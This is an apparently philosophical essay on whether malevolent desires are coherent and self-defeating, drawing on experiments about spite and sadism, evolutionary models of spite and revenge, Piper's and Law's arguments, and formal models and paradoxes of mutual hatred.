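Economists have mostly studied the willingness to make others poorer. In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald (2001) put people in groups of four, where they won money by betting. Some players also received extra money arbitrarily. Each player could then pay to destroy the others' winnings anonymously, at a price of up to a quarter of the amount destroyed. About 62 percent of players did so, and together they destroyed around half of everything the groups had earned.

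Players had to pay to destroy others' money, which rules out financial gain as a motive. The experiment is much weaker evidence against fairness as a motive, because the players who hadn't received the extra money mostly destroyed the winnings of those who had. The players who had received it destroyed the money of rich and poor alike, perhaps because they expected the others to destroy theirs. Status could have motivated any of the players, since someone who pays one pound to destroy four of a rival's ends up better off relative to that rival.

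Players had less reason to resent each other in Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh's *The pleasure of being nasty* (2009). Two players each had some money and decided simultaneously how much of the other's to destroy. Neither gained any money by doing so. When victims could tell that the other player was responsible, players destroyed money in fewer than 10 percent of decisions. When chance might also destroy some of the money, so that victims couldn't tell who was to blame, players did so in almost 40 percent of decisions.

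In a later variant by Abbink and Benedikt Herrmann, *The Moral Costs of Nastiness* (2011), each pair played only once, and players had to pay to destroy the other's money. About a tenth did so when the victim would know, and about a quarter did when the victim wouldn't.

Players destroyed less when the victim knew about it, whereas players who wanted to intimidate their partners or show them who was in charge should have destroyed more. This counts against public dominance as a motive, and it suggests that shame or fear of retaliation holds back an inclination that many people have. But a player who destroys in secret still ends up ahead of his partner and knows it, so Hume's explanation fits well. He may also expect his partner to do the same to him. Curiosity and boredom are likely motives too, because destroying money is the only thing to do in the laboratory game.

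These results show that many people will harm others without provocation, at a cost to themselves. But they are weak evidence that anyone wanted the victim to suffer, because losing a few pounds is hardly suffering and none of the players could see how the victim felt about it.

### Killing insects and blasting strangers

Erin Buckels, Daniel Jones and Delroy Paulhus (2013) came closer to testing for cruelty in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*. They asked 71 participants to choose one of four unpleasant jobs: killing pill bugs, helping the experimenter kill them, cleaning dirty toilets, or putting a hand in painfully cold water. The bugs had names such as Muffin and Ike, and the killing machine was a modified coffee grinder that made a crunching sound. A hidden barrier kept the bugs alive.

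Just under 27 percent of the participants chose to kill the bugs, and the same share chose to help. About 34 percent chose the toilets and 13 percent the cold water. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about sadistic impulses were more likely to choose killing, even after the psychologists controlled for fear of insects, sensitivity to disgust and other antisocial traits. Among the killers, those with higher scores also said they enjoyed it more.

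The bugs had done nothing to anyone, so revenge and fairness seem unlikely motives for killing them, and it is hard to see how doing so could raise a person's status. The task doesn't rule out curiosity, because a coffee grinder for insects is much more interesting than a dirty toilet. Since every alternative was unpleasant, some people probably chose the grinder as the least bad option. It is also unclear whether those who enjoyed it liked killing the bugs or liked the crunching sound.

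In a second experiment, students played a game against an opponent and could blast him with loud noise. The opponent never blasted them back. When blasting him took no effort, several antisocial traits predicted who would do it. In another condition, students had to earn each blast by tediously counting letters in meaningless text, and only their sadism scores predicted who would do the work.

This is better evidence than the bug-killing, because the victim was a person and the students had to do something tedious to harm him. He had done nothing to give them cause for revenge. But he was an opponent, so a student who blasted him may have wanted to beat or humiliate him. A bored student may also have done it to liven up the session.

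David Chester, Nathan DeWall and Brian Enjaian (2019) tested the same idea much more widely in *Sadism and Aggressive Behavior*. In eight studies with 2,255 participants, more sadistic people were more aggressive both to people who had provoked them and to people who hadn't. More sadistic people also felt better during the aggression, though worse afterwards. Their pleasure depended on believing that the victim had suffered. If they had only enjoyed the noise or the novelty of the apparatus, their beliefs about the victim's suffering shouldn't have mattered.

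In *On the Relation of Boredom and Sadistic Aggression* (2021), Stefan Pfattheicher and colleagues gave 129 people a coffee grinder and three named maggots, and showed them a film. Some watched an interesting documentary, and others watched a waterfall for twenty minutes. Thirteen people put at least one maggot in the grinder, and twelve of them had been watching the waterfall. The maggots survived. In further experiments, bored participants were also more likely to cut other people's pay.

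This makes the earlier results look less sinister, since even people with low sadism scores became crueller when they were bored and had nothing else to do. But when participants had other options, boredom made only the more sadistic ones crueller. A bored person who chooses cruelty over a harmless activity isn't just looking for any distraction, though he may find cruelty the most exciting option.

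### Dominance, and what the questionnaires measure

Much of this evidence depends on questionnaires meant to identify sadists. Lucy Foulkes (2019), in *Sadism: Review of an elusive construct*, objects that these questionnaires may instead identify people who enjoy dominating others. Such people will often hurt others and enjoy it, so they may score high even if they are indifferent to the pain itself.

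Some of the questionnaire items are open to this objection. The Short Sadistic Impulse Scale includes the statement "I have humiliated others to keep them in line", which describes cruelty as a way of controlling people. It also includes "I have hurt people because I could", where the appeal could be power, and "Sometimes I get so angry I want to hurt people", which is about anger. Other questionnaires include items about excitement at fist fights, which most boxing fans would report. Only a few items, such as "I enjoy seeing people hurt", are about suffering itself, and even someone who agrees with that one may want to see people hurt only because he enjoys it.

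The finding that sadists' pleasure depends on their victims' suffering is only a partial answer to Foulkes, because a victim's pain is also the best sign that somebody has dominated him. A bully who wants only to dominate will also be disappointed if his insults leave his victim unmoved, because he will have failed.

An experiment could separate the desire to dominate from the desire for others to suffer by offering participants a choice between two outcomes. In the first, the victim submits completely and feels no pain. In the second, the victim is in pain but blames bad luck and never learns that a person caused it. Participants who want to dominate should choose the first, and those who want suffering should choose the second. None of the experiments described above offered this choice.

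Cases outside the laboratory are more extreme but less controlled. Some people send flashing images to strangers with epilepsy to cause seizures. They usually make no money from it, and they often hide their names, which makes status a less obvious motive unless they have friends to boast to. But the motive isn't always pure malice. In 2016 somebody sent such an image to the journalist Kurt Eichenwald, who has epilepsy, with a message saying that he deserved a seizure for his posts. Eichenwald had a seizure. The sender clearly wanted him to suffer, but claimed to want it because of what he had written.

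People who torture strangers in secret, with no grievance against them, are the hardest cases to explain by some other motive. A killer who goes to great trouble to prolong such a victim's agony isn't after money or revenge, but he may want total control over another person, or sexual excitement. His own account is of limited use, since he has reasons to lie and may not know his motive. It would be surprising if none of these people had ever wanted the pain itself, but that is a judgment about what is likely, and someone who shares Butler's view of human nature can reject it.

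### The stronger evidence from revenge

The case for an intrinsic desire to harm is much stronger when the target has done something wrong. In *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, Molly Crockett, Yagiz Özdemir and Ernst Fehr (2014) let people pay to reduce the earnings of someone who had violated a fairness norm. In some cases, the offender would never find out he had been punished. Such a punishment can't teach him a lesson or deter him, but both the victims of the unfairness and uninvolved observers often paid for it.

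Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley (2008) report in *Psychological Aspects of Retributive Justice* that when people decide how severe a punishment should be, they focus more on how bad the offence was than on whether the punishment will prevent further harm.

These people seem to want the offender to lose something whether or not any good comes of it. That fits Hume's claim that the desire to punish our enemies is an instinct like hunger, but not Aristotle's example of Odysseus, who needed the Cyclops to know who had blinded him. Still, the experiments don't rule out fairness as the motive. Taking away money that an offender gained by cheating restores the balance, and a person might want that without wanting the offender to feel anything.

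They also leave open whether the desire depends on the offender's guilt and would end if the "offender" turned out to have pressed the wrong button by accident. Hatred is a better candidate for an unconditional desire, because people who hate someone often keep wanting that person to suffer even after their original complaint turns out to be false.

### How evolution could favour costly harm

In *Selfish and Spiteful Behaviour in an Evolutionary Model* (1970), the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when natural selection can spread behaviour that reduces both an animal's own offspring and a rival's. An animal that behaves this way leaves fewer descendants than one that leaves its rivals alone, so natural selection might be expected to remove any desire to do such harm.

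Let *c* be the number of offspring that an act costs the animal that performs it, and *b* the number it adds to the animal on the receiving end. Let *r* be how closely the two are related. A gene for the act spreads when

*rb* − *c* > 0.

Biologists mostly use this rule to explain why animals help their relatives. When an animal harms another, *b* is negative. The act also lowers the harming animal's own fitness, so the rule can hold only if *r* is negative too.

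Relatedness can be negative because it is measured against the average of the population in which the animals compete. It equals the victim's chance of carrying a gene minus the population average, divided by the attacker's chance minus that same average. Suppose that half the population carries a gene for attacking, and the attacker certainly has it. If he picks a victim at random, the victim's chance is 0.5, which is the average, so *r* is zero. Harming the victim then does nothing to spread the gene, and the attacker reduces his own reproduction for no benefit.

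Now suppose he can recognize a group in which only 30 percent carry the gene, and attacks one of its members. His relatedness to the victim is (0.3 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or −0.4. If he gives up one offspring to deprive the victim of three, the sum is (−0.4 × −3) − 1 = 0.2, and the gene spreads. If the same sacrifice deprives the victim of only two, the sum is −0.2 and the gene declines. For the gene to spread, he has to do more than two and a half times as much damage as he suffers. It spreads because the victim's lost offspring leave room for others, who are more likely to carry it.

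If an attacker can't recognize such victims, selection can favor his attacks only in a very small population. The average relatedness to him includes his relatedness to himself, so everyone else falls slightly below it. In a closed population of *N* unrelated individuals, his relatedness to each of the others is −1/(*N* − 1). With eleven individuals that is −0.1, so he must do more than ten times as much damage as he suffers, and with 101 he must do more than a hundred times as much.

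Some animals meet these demanding conditions. The wasp *Copidosoma floridanum* lays its eggs inside moth eggs, and each wasp egg divides into many genetically identical larvae, which grow inside the caterpillar. Some larvae become soldiers, which never reproduce. They kill larvae that came from other eggs, leaving more of the caterpillar for their own clones.

Humans have lived in larger and more mixed groups, so negative relatedness probably explains little of our cruelty. When people accept a loss to hurt someone, they or their families more often get something back later. Biologists wouldn't call that spite, because they count costs over a whole lifetime.

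### Why revenge works best as an end in itself

Deterrence is the most obvious benefit a person can get from making someone else suffer. Suppose a thief can steal a herder's cow, which is worth 100 to either of them. Once the thief has eaten the cow, the herder can't get it back, but could still hunt the thief down. The herder would lose another 150 by doing so, and the thief would lose 300.

If the herder cares only about his own wealth, he won't go after the thief, because that would cost him another 150 and gain him nothing. The thief can predict this, so he steals the cow and is 100 better off. But if the herder wants thieves to suffer enough to spend 150 on it, the thief can expect to end up 200 worse off, so he leaves the cow alone and the herder never has to spend the money. The economist Robert Frank makes an argument of this kind in *Passions Within Reason* (1988).

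A calculating herder could deter theft nearly as well as a vengeful one if he expected to meet many thieves, because hunting down one of them would discourage the rest. But he would let a thief go if there were no others to deter, or if no one would ever hear of the punishment, so a thief who could arrange such a situation would be safe. The vengeful herder would punish that thief anyway, because he isn't punishing in order to deter. His desire for revenge deters reliably only if he wants the thief to suffer for its own sake.

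The thief also has to know that the herder is vengeful. If the herder's anger doesn't show, and nobody has heard what he did last time, his desire for revenge protects nothing and may cost him 150. A herder who only pretends to be vengeful will do better than a vengeful one until somebody calls his bluff.

This argument explains a limited kind of malevolence. A herder who hurt people whether or not they had robbed him would give them no reason not to rob him. So deterrence should favour people who want wrongdoers to suffer, and who stop wanting it once the wrongdoer has been punished. The argument doesn't explain why anyone would want innocent strangers to suffer. Deterrence may be why revenge is found everywhere while unprovoked torture is rare.

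Explanations of unprovoked cruelty are more speculative. Frightening enemies and dominating neighbours may have helped people survive and have children, and those who enjoyed it may have done it more. Victor Nell (2006), in *Cruelty's Rewards*, traces the pleasure back to hunting, arguing that predators excited by their prey's struggles and blood would have hunted better.

None of this makes torturing a stranger in a cellar useful to anyone. The torturer has presumably inherited inclinations that helped his ancestors fight or hunt, and now directs them at something else. Even if that is right, he may have inherited a love of domination rather than a desire for others' pain.

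### Where a desire comes from and what it is for

People can want revenge for its own sake even if the desire evolved because revenge deterred thieves. Similarly, parents love their children for their own sake, though parental love evolved because it helped genes to spread. People who use contraception still want sex, though sexual desire evolved because it led to reproduction.

Butler saw the mistake long before the theory of natural selection. He says that hunger exists to preserve the person who has it, but that the object of hunger "is merely food". Someone who had never thought about survival would still eat. Butler credits Providence with this arrangement and a biologist would credit evolution, but in either case the purpose that explains why we have a desire needn't be part of what we want.

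We have to ask separately what produced a desire and what would satisfy it. To find out whether a vengeful man wants deterrence, we can offer him a punishment that deters nobody, as Crockett and her colleagues did. If he still wants to punish, deterrence isn't his aim, even if deterrence is the whole reason human beings are vengeful. Conversely, the killing by soldier wasp larvae fits Hamilton's rule exactly, but the larvae probably don't want their victims to suffer, or even know that they can.

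An evolutionary explanation can't prove that a desire is intrinsic either. A man might inherit only a love of power and learn as a boy that hurting people gives him power. His cruelty would be instrumental, at least at first. John Stuart Mill observed that misers start by wanting money for what it buys and end up wanting the money itself, and a bully could come to want other people's pain in the same way.

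A desire that helped our ancestors also may not help us now. The herder's descendant may live in a city with police and insurance, where people wouldn't steal from him more often if he were forgiving. His desire to see a thief suffer can still be as strong as the herder's, and he can go to prison for acting on it.

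## Whether the pursuit of others' suffering defeats itself

A man who goes to prison for taking revenge has harmed himself, but he may still have got what he wanted. His revenge would have defeated itself only if it had left his enemy suffering less than if the man had done nothing. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit similarly called a theory self-defeating if people who try to achieve the aims it gives them end up achieving those aims less well.

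It therefore matters why a cruel person hurts people. If he does it because he expects to enjoy it, any misery it brings him counts against his aim. But if he wants them to suffer for its own sake, he might think their suffering is worth his own misery.

### What cruelty does to the cruel

Adrian Piper argues in *The Problem of Moral Motivation*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, that satisfying sadistic desires always destroys the self, and does so more than being a sadist's victim does. She defines a sadist as someone who enjoys being the one who inflicts suffering, and calls a person who merely enjoys other people's suffering spiteful.

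Piper starts with the victim. She thinks a person's self holds together partly because the world around him has some order. An attack leaves him with memories of aggression, and images of pain and disorder replace the order he relied on. Piper compares this to a text corrupted by foreign insertions. As such experiences accumulate, the victim stops connecting well-being with stability and becomes less sensitive to what threatens it. Eventually he may hardly care whether his own behaviour destroys him or other people.

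The attacker goes through much of this too. A guard who beats a prisoner sees the blood and hears the screams, so he forms similar memories. But the guard also starts the violence, and every beating gets him used to attacking the world that his self depends on for order. Piper concludes that he brutalizes himself further each time. Her argument doesn't rely on guilt, shame or punishment, so it is meant to apply even to a sadist who has no conscience and never gets caught.

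In *Review of Michael Slote's Goods and Virtues* (1986), Piper argues against Slote's 1983 book. According to Piper, Slote holds that inherently vicious pleasures, including sadistic ones, may be personal goods for a virtuous person who has them, even though they give him no reason to act. On this view, if a kind man notices that he is enjoying a rival's pain, the enjoyment may be good for him, but he has no reason to seek more of it.

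Slote and Piper could both be partly right, because a pleasure can be good for someone even if getting it does him more harm than good. Law (2008), in *Evil Pleasure is Good for You!*, tests this by imagining three people near a public torture session: a good person who is sickened by it, a sadist who watches and enjoys it, and a sadist who would have enjoyed it but walks past without noticing. Law is willing to grant that the good person is best off. But he thinks the sadist who missed the torture is worse off than the one who saw it, since he has the same bad character without the pleasure.

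Piper could reply that watching the torture made the second man's character worse. Law anticipates this and asks us to suppose that both sadists are already so hardened that one more session doesn't affect their characters. Pleasure is then the only difference between them. Law seems right about the single session, but this doesn't show that becoming a hardened sadist was good for either man, and Piper's argument is mostly about that longer process.

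Law also discusses Geoffrey Scarre's argument that sadists can't benefit from their pleasures because well-being requires self-respect, and self-respect requires respect for others. Law replies that a racist can respect himself for being honest in business and good to his family. He might respect himself more deeply if he recognized everybody's humanity, but that doesn't mean he has no self-respect now.

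Piper's comparison between tormentor and victim is harder to accept. A prisoner has broken ribs and may be terrified for years, while the guard chooses when the beating starts and then goes home. Piper compares only what each experience does to the integrity of the self, but even that comparison is odd if the prisoner dies. If the guard were worse off overall, we should feel sorrier for him than for the prisoner. According to a review of Gabriele Taylor's *Deadly Vices*, pity is hardly our main response to a torturer's glee, and malice may be the worst of the vices, but surely not because of what it does to the malicious person.

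It is also unclear why inflicting pain should make the world seem disordered to the person inflicting it. A torturer who follows a timetable may find his prison more orderly than the street outside. Surgeons and butchers often see blood without losing their sense of order, so Piper must show that aggression itself causes the loss, and she offers little evidence that it does. A minister who wants prisoners to suffer and signs the orders, but never visits the prison, has no violent experiences to remember, so her argument doesn't apply to him.

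Some writers have seen the sadist as damaged for other reasons. Roche argues in *The Enigma of the Will* that the Marquis de Sade, though reputed simply to recommend cruel pleasures, makes the sadistic will look pathological, perhaps despite himself. Schopenhauer held that tormentor and victim are at bottom the same being, which would make all cruelty a kind of self-harm. Piper's argument doesn't depend on either claim, and part of it is a psychological claim that we can compare with evidence.

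### How people feel after hurting someone

Some of the most relevant evidence comes from experiments by Chester, DeWall and Enjaian, in which more sadistic people felt better during aggression but worse afterwards. Chester explains in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that participants could blast another person with harsh noise, or decide how much hot sauce someone who hated spicy food had to eat. When the psychologists told participants that the noise had been only a little annoying, the more sadistic ones enjoyed the aggression less than others.

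The bad feelings that followed included sadness and anger. According to the University of Kentucky, Chester said the team had expected the opposite. *Sadism and Aggressive Behavior* concludes that sadistic aggression ultimately backfires.

Pursuing others' suffering may backfire on someone who hurts people in order to feel good, if he feels bad for long enough afterwards. But a worse mood later doesn't settle whether he lost more than he gained. Chester compares this low mood to a hangover and suggests that sadists might deal with it by looking for another victim. If Chester is right, someone who wants others to suffer for its own sake will be sadder but will also hurt more people, and so get more of what he wants.

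These results don't clearly support Piper either. She thinks cruelty makes people less sensitive to what they are doing, so the most brutalized people should feel little after hurting someone. Sadness after a noise blast seems more like a reaction they would have lost. A bug-grinding study described in *Sadism and Personality Disorders* fits her prediction better. Experimenters told participants to start by grinding either one bug or five, and those who started with five had more favourable changes in mood.

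Some evidence also comes from people who have done much worse things. In *Combat high or traumatic stress*, about half of 95 fighters agreed that it had been exciting to make an opponent really suffer, and almost a quarter said they had got used to cruelty. Fighters who had committed more violent offences tended to enjoy aggression more, but they did not tend to have more symptoms of traumatic stress. If hurting people damaged the self the way being hurt does, we might expect the most violent fighters to have more of these symptoms.

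Piper could say that brutalization shows itself as indifference, and that a person who feels fine may be badly damaged. That may be true, but she would then have to explain why it counts as damage to him. If he is calm, thinks clearly and gets what he wants, it is mainly other people who have reason to wish he were different.

Hurting others doesn't reliably make the person who does it feel worse. Neuroscience News' *Revenge is Sweet* quotes the abstract of an earlier paper by Chester and DeWall, in which rejected people were in a bad mood until they had a chance to be aggressive. Afterwards, they felt as good as people who hadn't been rejected.

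All of this evidence is about human beings. Law points out that even if every actual sadist suffered more after his cruelty than he had enjoyed during it, there is no obvious reason why this would be true of every possible agent. We can imagine a mind that wants others to be in pain and knows that a scream means pain, but isn't disturbed by the memory of the scream and doesn't behave differently because of it. Such a mind would not suffer after its cruelty or grow coarser over time.

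Piper might answer that any agent, however it is built, needs an orderly picture of the world to act. That is plausible, but a tormentor can wreck his victim's life and still have an orderly picture of the damage. To show that cruelty destroys any intelligent agent that practices it, Piper would need to show that causing disorder in someone else's life must cause disorder in one's own mind, and this doesn't seem true even of all humans.

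### Honour among thieves

Cruelty might instead fail because of how other people respond to it. In the first book of Plato's *Republic*, Thrasymachus claims that injustice is stronger than justice. Socrates asks whether a city, an army or a band of thieves could carry out an unjust plan if its members wronged one another. Thrasymachus admits that it couldn't, because the members would hate each other and quarrel. Socrates concludes that thieves who succeed must treat one another with some justice, and that completely unjust people couldn't achieve anything together.

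He then says that injustice also sets a single person at odds with himself and leaves him unable to act. This doesn't follow. Thieves quarrel because each wants the loot. A man who wants nothing except his neighbour's misery has no conflicting desires, and may be more single-minded than most good people.

Thieves who work together don't have to care about one another. They only have to keep their agreements, and they can do that while treating everyone else abominably. Earlier in the same book, as *Love and Hatred* notes, Socrates rejects the principle of helping friends and harming enemies. But a gang that followed this principle would avoid the problem he raises about thieves, because its members could be loyal to each other for life.

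The problem is worse for people who want everyone else to suffer, including their partners. Suppose two of them can torment twenty strangers a year by working together, but only three each by working alone. Each could also betray the other, which would satisfy him as much as tormenting five strangers but would end the partnership. Betrayal would leave him with seventeen fewer victims a year, so he will not betray his partner as long as he expects the partnership to last at least about another four months.

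If both partners know when the partnership will end, each has a reason to strike shortly before then and a reason to strike first, so they may never dare to start working together. But if neither knows, they could work together for decades without either wishing the other well.

The most extreme tormentors might cooperate best. Two people who each want as much suffering in the world as possible, no matter whose, have the same goal. Neither would betray the other if that reduced the total, and either might agree to suffer if that increased it. Plato's problem affects people who want *others* to suffer but mind suffering themselves.

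Most people don't want to join this kind of partnership. They avoid cruel people, hit back at them and lock them up. In Abbink and Sadrieh's game, players destroyed far less of each other's money when their victims could tell who had done it, perhaps partly because they feared retaliation. Someone who openly wants everybody to suffer will have few friends or customers, and may soon have no chance to hurt anyone.

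An intelligent agent who wants others to suffer can foresee how they would react. He therefore has good reason to hide what he wants, keep his promises and be pleasant to anyone who could harm him. He could be a reliable colleague for thirty years while secretly torturing stray cats, which can't report him. Some agents might even rewrite their own goals to win trust. But an agent can be careful and still want others to suffer, and being careful is often the best way to make them suffer.

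Retaliation can also help him. If he wants one particular family to suffer, he loses when that family's friends burn down his house. But if he wants two villages to be miserable, he could secretly kill one man from each and let each village blame the other. Every act of revenge would then add to the misery he wants.

Piper (2008), in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, argues that disregard for other people's pain defeats itself when a whole society practises it. She discusses an anthropological account of the Yanomamo, which she concedes may be inaccurate, in which men shoot their wives in the thigh for being slow with dinner. Piper objects that this custom of fierceness kills a quarter of the men and leaves the wives unable to get dinner. She thinks any custom of generally ignoring pain will fail similarly, because people who follow it can't solve prisoner's dilemmas.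 In a prisoner's dilemma, each person does better by betraying the others, but if everyone does so, they all end up worse off than if nobody had.

This is a good objection to the custom if the purpose is to get dinner, but it doesn't apply to a husband who shoots his wife because he wants her in pain, since he gets what he wants. Piper's argument is also about what happens when everyone behaves this way, whereas a cruel man in a society of considerate people benefits from their consideration.

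Finally, an agent might be too strong to need partners or fear enemies. No human being has ever been that strong. Hume remarks in *Of the First Principles of Government* that a tyrant may drive his subjects like animals, but he has to win over his soldiers. In the second *Enquiry*, though, Hume imagines rational creatures living among us who are too weak to ever resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thinks humanity would require us to treat them gently, but we wouldn't, strictly speaking, owe them justice. If an agent were that much stronger than us and had no humanity in Hume's sense, we couldn't give it any reason to stop hurting us.

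### Goals that end with their holder

Someone could coherently want everybody dead, himself included. Some people think that a wish for everyone to suffer or die must defeat itself because it would destroy the person who wishes it. This objection doesn't apply to malevolent desires, which by definition concern only others.

Suppose someone who wants everyone dead, himself included, sets off a bomb that kills every living person. He won't be there to know it worked or to be pleased, but he will have achieved his aim. We already accept this about better goals. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends has achieved his aim if they live, though he never finds out.

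A person who wants everyone dead, including himself, can't enjoy his success or make use of it. But he has to stay alive until he is sure that everyone else will die, so for most of his life he may take better care of himself than other people do.

Someone who wants everyone, himself included, to suffer at every moment would fail if seeing universal misery made him happy, because he would no longer be miserable himself. But people aren't always happy when they get what they want. He might have a terrible toothache throughout, or success might depress him. He could also settle for a world in which everyone always suffers, except that he has brief moments of satisfaction. That would be very close to what he wanted.

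Success can also use up the victims, which matters only if the goal is an activity rather than a result. A killer who wants everyone on an island dead has succeeded when the last islander dies, but one who wants to go on killing has no one left to kill. If he is intelligent, the second killer will kill no faster than the population grows, as sensible hunters do with deer. If there are 1,000 islanders and their numbers grow by 2 percent a year, he can kill twenty of them every year indefinitely.

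The same is true if he wants as many deaths as possible over time. He then needs people to be born, so he might build maternity hospitals. This policy is strange and horrible, but it doesn't defeat his goal. He would defeat it only if he killed everyone at once, which would be a failure of self-control or planning.

Victims who survive torment can go numb or lose hope, and further torment may then hurt them less. A tormentor who wants as much pain as possible therefore has a reason to let them rest. Here too, a tormentor may defeat his own purpose only because he is stupid, and the claim being tested is about intelligent agents.

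### Two people who hate each other

Ill will can produce a more interesting difficulty if each person's welfare depends on the other's. Suppose that two enemies each have some ordinary good fortune, such as health or money, and that each is also worse off the better off his enemy is. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be their ordinary good fortune, and let *w*₁ and *w*₂ be how well off they are altogether. The numbers *a* and *b* measure how strongly each hates the other:

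*w*₁ = *x*₁ − *a w*₂

*w*₂ = *x*₂ − *b w*₁

There is a loop here, because *w*₁ depends on *w*₂, which depends on *w*₁. To solve it, we put the second equation into the first, which gives *w*₁ = *x*₁ − *a x*₂ + *ab w*₁. If *ab* isn't 1, we can rearrange this as

*w*₁ = (*x*₁ − *a x*₂) / (1 − *ab*).

Now suppose both enemies have 10 units of ordinary good fortune and hate each other equally. The table shows their welfare at three strengths of hatred, and how it changes if the first enemy's good fortune rises from 10 to 13.

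| *a* and *b* | Welfare when both have 10 | Welfare when the first has 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.67 each | 10.67 for the first, 4.67 for the second |
| 1 | any two numbers that add up to 10 | no solution |
| 2 | 3.33 each | 2.33 for the first, 5.33 for the second |

As one would expect, when the hatred is 0.5, two people who hate each other are both worse off for it. If one of them has good luck, he gains and his enemy loses.

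When it is 1, the two welfares add up to 10 in both equations. They could be 5 and 5, or 100 and −90, and the equations don't determine which. If one enemy then gets luckier, the welfares have to add up to both 13 and 10, which is impossible.

When the hatred is 2, there is again a single solution, but it has the wrong sign. The first man's luck makes him worse off and his enemy better off, although he likes being lucky and his enemy hates it. One extra unit of luck raises the first man's welfare by 1, which lowers his enemy's by 2, which raises the first man's by another 4, and so on without end. With a hatred of 0.5 these effects shrink at each step and settle down, but with a hatred of 2 they grow, so the two men would never reach the solution in the table.

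*Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra, 2020) describes the economist Ted Bergstrom's version of the last case. Hatfield and McCoy hate each other with a strength of 2. Each enjoys whiskey and can drink up to one unit of it. By the formula, each man lowers his own welfare by drinking, so both abstain and end up with a welfare of 0. If each had drunk his full unit, both would have had a welfare of 1/3.

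This doesn't prove that intense hatred defeats itself. The men abstain only because the formula has reversed the effect of the whiskey, and the formula describes a balance that real people would never reach. Real people also can't become infinitely happy or miserable. If we go back to the two enemies with 10 units each and limit welfare to between −100 and 100, there are three solutions. In one, both men have 3.33. In each of the others, one man has 100 and his enemy has −100. A small push away from the even solution sends them to one of these extremes, where the winner's hatred hasn't defeated itself.

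Moderate hatred can even have good results. Ray and Vohra consider situations they call coherent, in which the effects don't grow without limit and each set of actions leads to exactly one set of welfares. The same must hold when some people's welfare is held fixed, and small changes in one person's welfare must never cause sudden jumps in another's. They prove that in these situations, if nobody can do better by changing only his own behaviour, then no other outcome would make someone better off without making somebody else worse off. This holds whether the people love each other, hate each other or do some of both. With a hatred of 0.5, Hatfield and McCoy both drink their whiskey, and no change could help one of them without hurting the other.

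But this theorem applies only if people affect each other solely through how well off they are. Hatfield hates McCoy's enjoyment of his whiskey, not the drinking itself, and he never hits McCoy or burns down his barn. Those actions would harm McCoy directly, and a feud in which both men took them could easily be a prisoner's dilemma. Ray and Vohra show that a prisoner's dilemma can't be one of their coherent games. So their theorem shows that hating somebody's welfare isn't enough to make a feud turn out badly for everyone, but it doesn't show that feuds turn out well.

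The loop also arises only if each person hates the other. The formula fails only when *ab* reaches 1, so if the second person doesn't care about the first, *b* is 0 and the formula works however intensely the first hates the second. Most victims of a sadist have never heard of him until he attacks them. They will probably hate him afterwards, but he may want only their physical pain, which doesn't depend on how well off he is.

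The same difficulty arises with love. If two people love each other, we replace the minus signs in the original equations with plus signs. With 10 units of good fortune each and a love of 0.5, both have a welfare of 20. With a love of 1, there is no solution, because each would have to be 10 units better off than the other. With a love of 2, each has a welfare of −10, despite their good fortune and their love for each other.

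Economists have studied the loving version a good deal. Bergstrom's *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue* (1989) includes a puzzle about Romeo and Juliet, who love spaghetti and each other. His *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (1999) works out when people who care about each other's welfare have definite levels of welfare. Ray and Vohra mention a couple in which each person's welfare is the square root of the other's. Both could have a welfare of 1, or both could have 0, and nothing else about them determines which. If loops like these showed that malevolence was incoherent, they would also show that love was.

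### Wanting someone not to get what they want

A sharper paradox arises without any numbers. Suppose Anna wants only that Ben doesn't get what he wants, and Ben wants only that Anna gets what she wants.

Suppose Anna wants only that Ben not get what he wants, and Ben wants only that Anna get what she wants. If Anna gets what she wants, then so does Ben, which means she doesn't get what she wants. If Anna doesn't get what she wants, then neither does Ben, which means she does get what she wants. Either way there is a contradiction, as with a card that has "The sentence on the other side is false" on the front and "The sentence on the other side is true" on the back.

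The natural conclusion is that neither Anna nor Ben has a desire that anything could satisfy or frustrate, because each desire is only about the other. If Ben also wanted a sandwich and Anna wanted him not to get it, there would be no difficulty, because her desire would be satisfied if he didn't get it.

The contradiction depends on both Anna's spite and Ben's kindness, and it disappears if they share the same attitude. If both were purely spiteful, exactly one of them would get what they wanted, and if both were purely kind, either both would or neither would. In each case, nothing would determine which. People get into the second position when they try to choose a restaurant and each wants only what the other wants.

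With three people, spite can cause a contradiction by itself. Suppose Anna wants only Ben to fail, Ben wants only Clara to fail, and Clara wants only Anna to fail. If Anna succeeds, Ben fails, so Clara succeeds, so Anna fails. If Anna fails, Ben succeeds, so Clara fails, so Anna succeeds.

These paradoxes are a problem for some kinds of spite, but only in unusual cases. If a spiteful agent wants to frustrate preferences that are themselves about whether it gets its way, there may be no fact about whether it has succeeded. But almost everyone also wants things that have nothing to do with the agent, such as food and sleep, and it can try to frustrate those desires.

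A desire for other people to feel pain doesn't have this problem. Suppose Anna wants Ben to have a toothache, and Ben still wants only that Anna gets what she wants. Whether Ben's tooth hurts depends on the condition of the tooth, not on whether either desire is satisfied. If it hurts, both of them get what they want, and if it doesn't, neither does.

The paradox could return if suffering were only a matter of not getting what one wants. Suppose someone's only wish is that everyone should suffer, himself included, and everybody else already does. If he suffers too, he has what he wants, so he doesn't suffer. If he doesn't suffer, he lacks what he wants, so he does. But suffering isn't only a matter of unmet desire, since a toothache hurts whether or not the person who has it wanted one.

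Even if Ben's only pain were distress at hearing that Anna hadn't got her way, there would be no contradiction, because the news takes time to reach him. On Monday he hears that she has failed, and is distressed. On Tuesday she hears about his distress and is delighted. On Wednesday he hears of her delight and cheers up, which disappoints her. Anna would get the suffering she wanted about half the time.

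## Whether a perfectly consistent sadist is irrational

A desire for others to suffer can be free of paradox and still be irrational. Whether it is depends on what can make a desire irrational, and David Hume thought very little could. In the *Treatise* he writes that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger, or to choose one's own ruin to spare a complete stranger the slightest uneasiness.

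Without recommending either preference, Hume argues that reason discovers what is true and false, and that a desire can't be either because it doesn't represent anything. Wanting to go to Rome can't be wrong in the way a map can be wrong about where Rome is.

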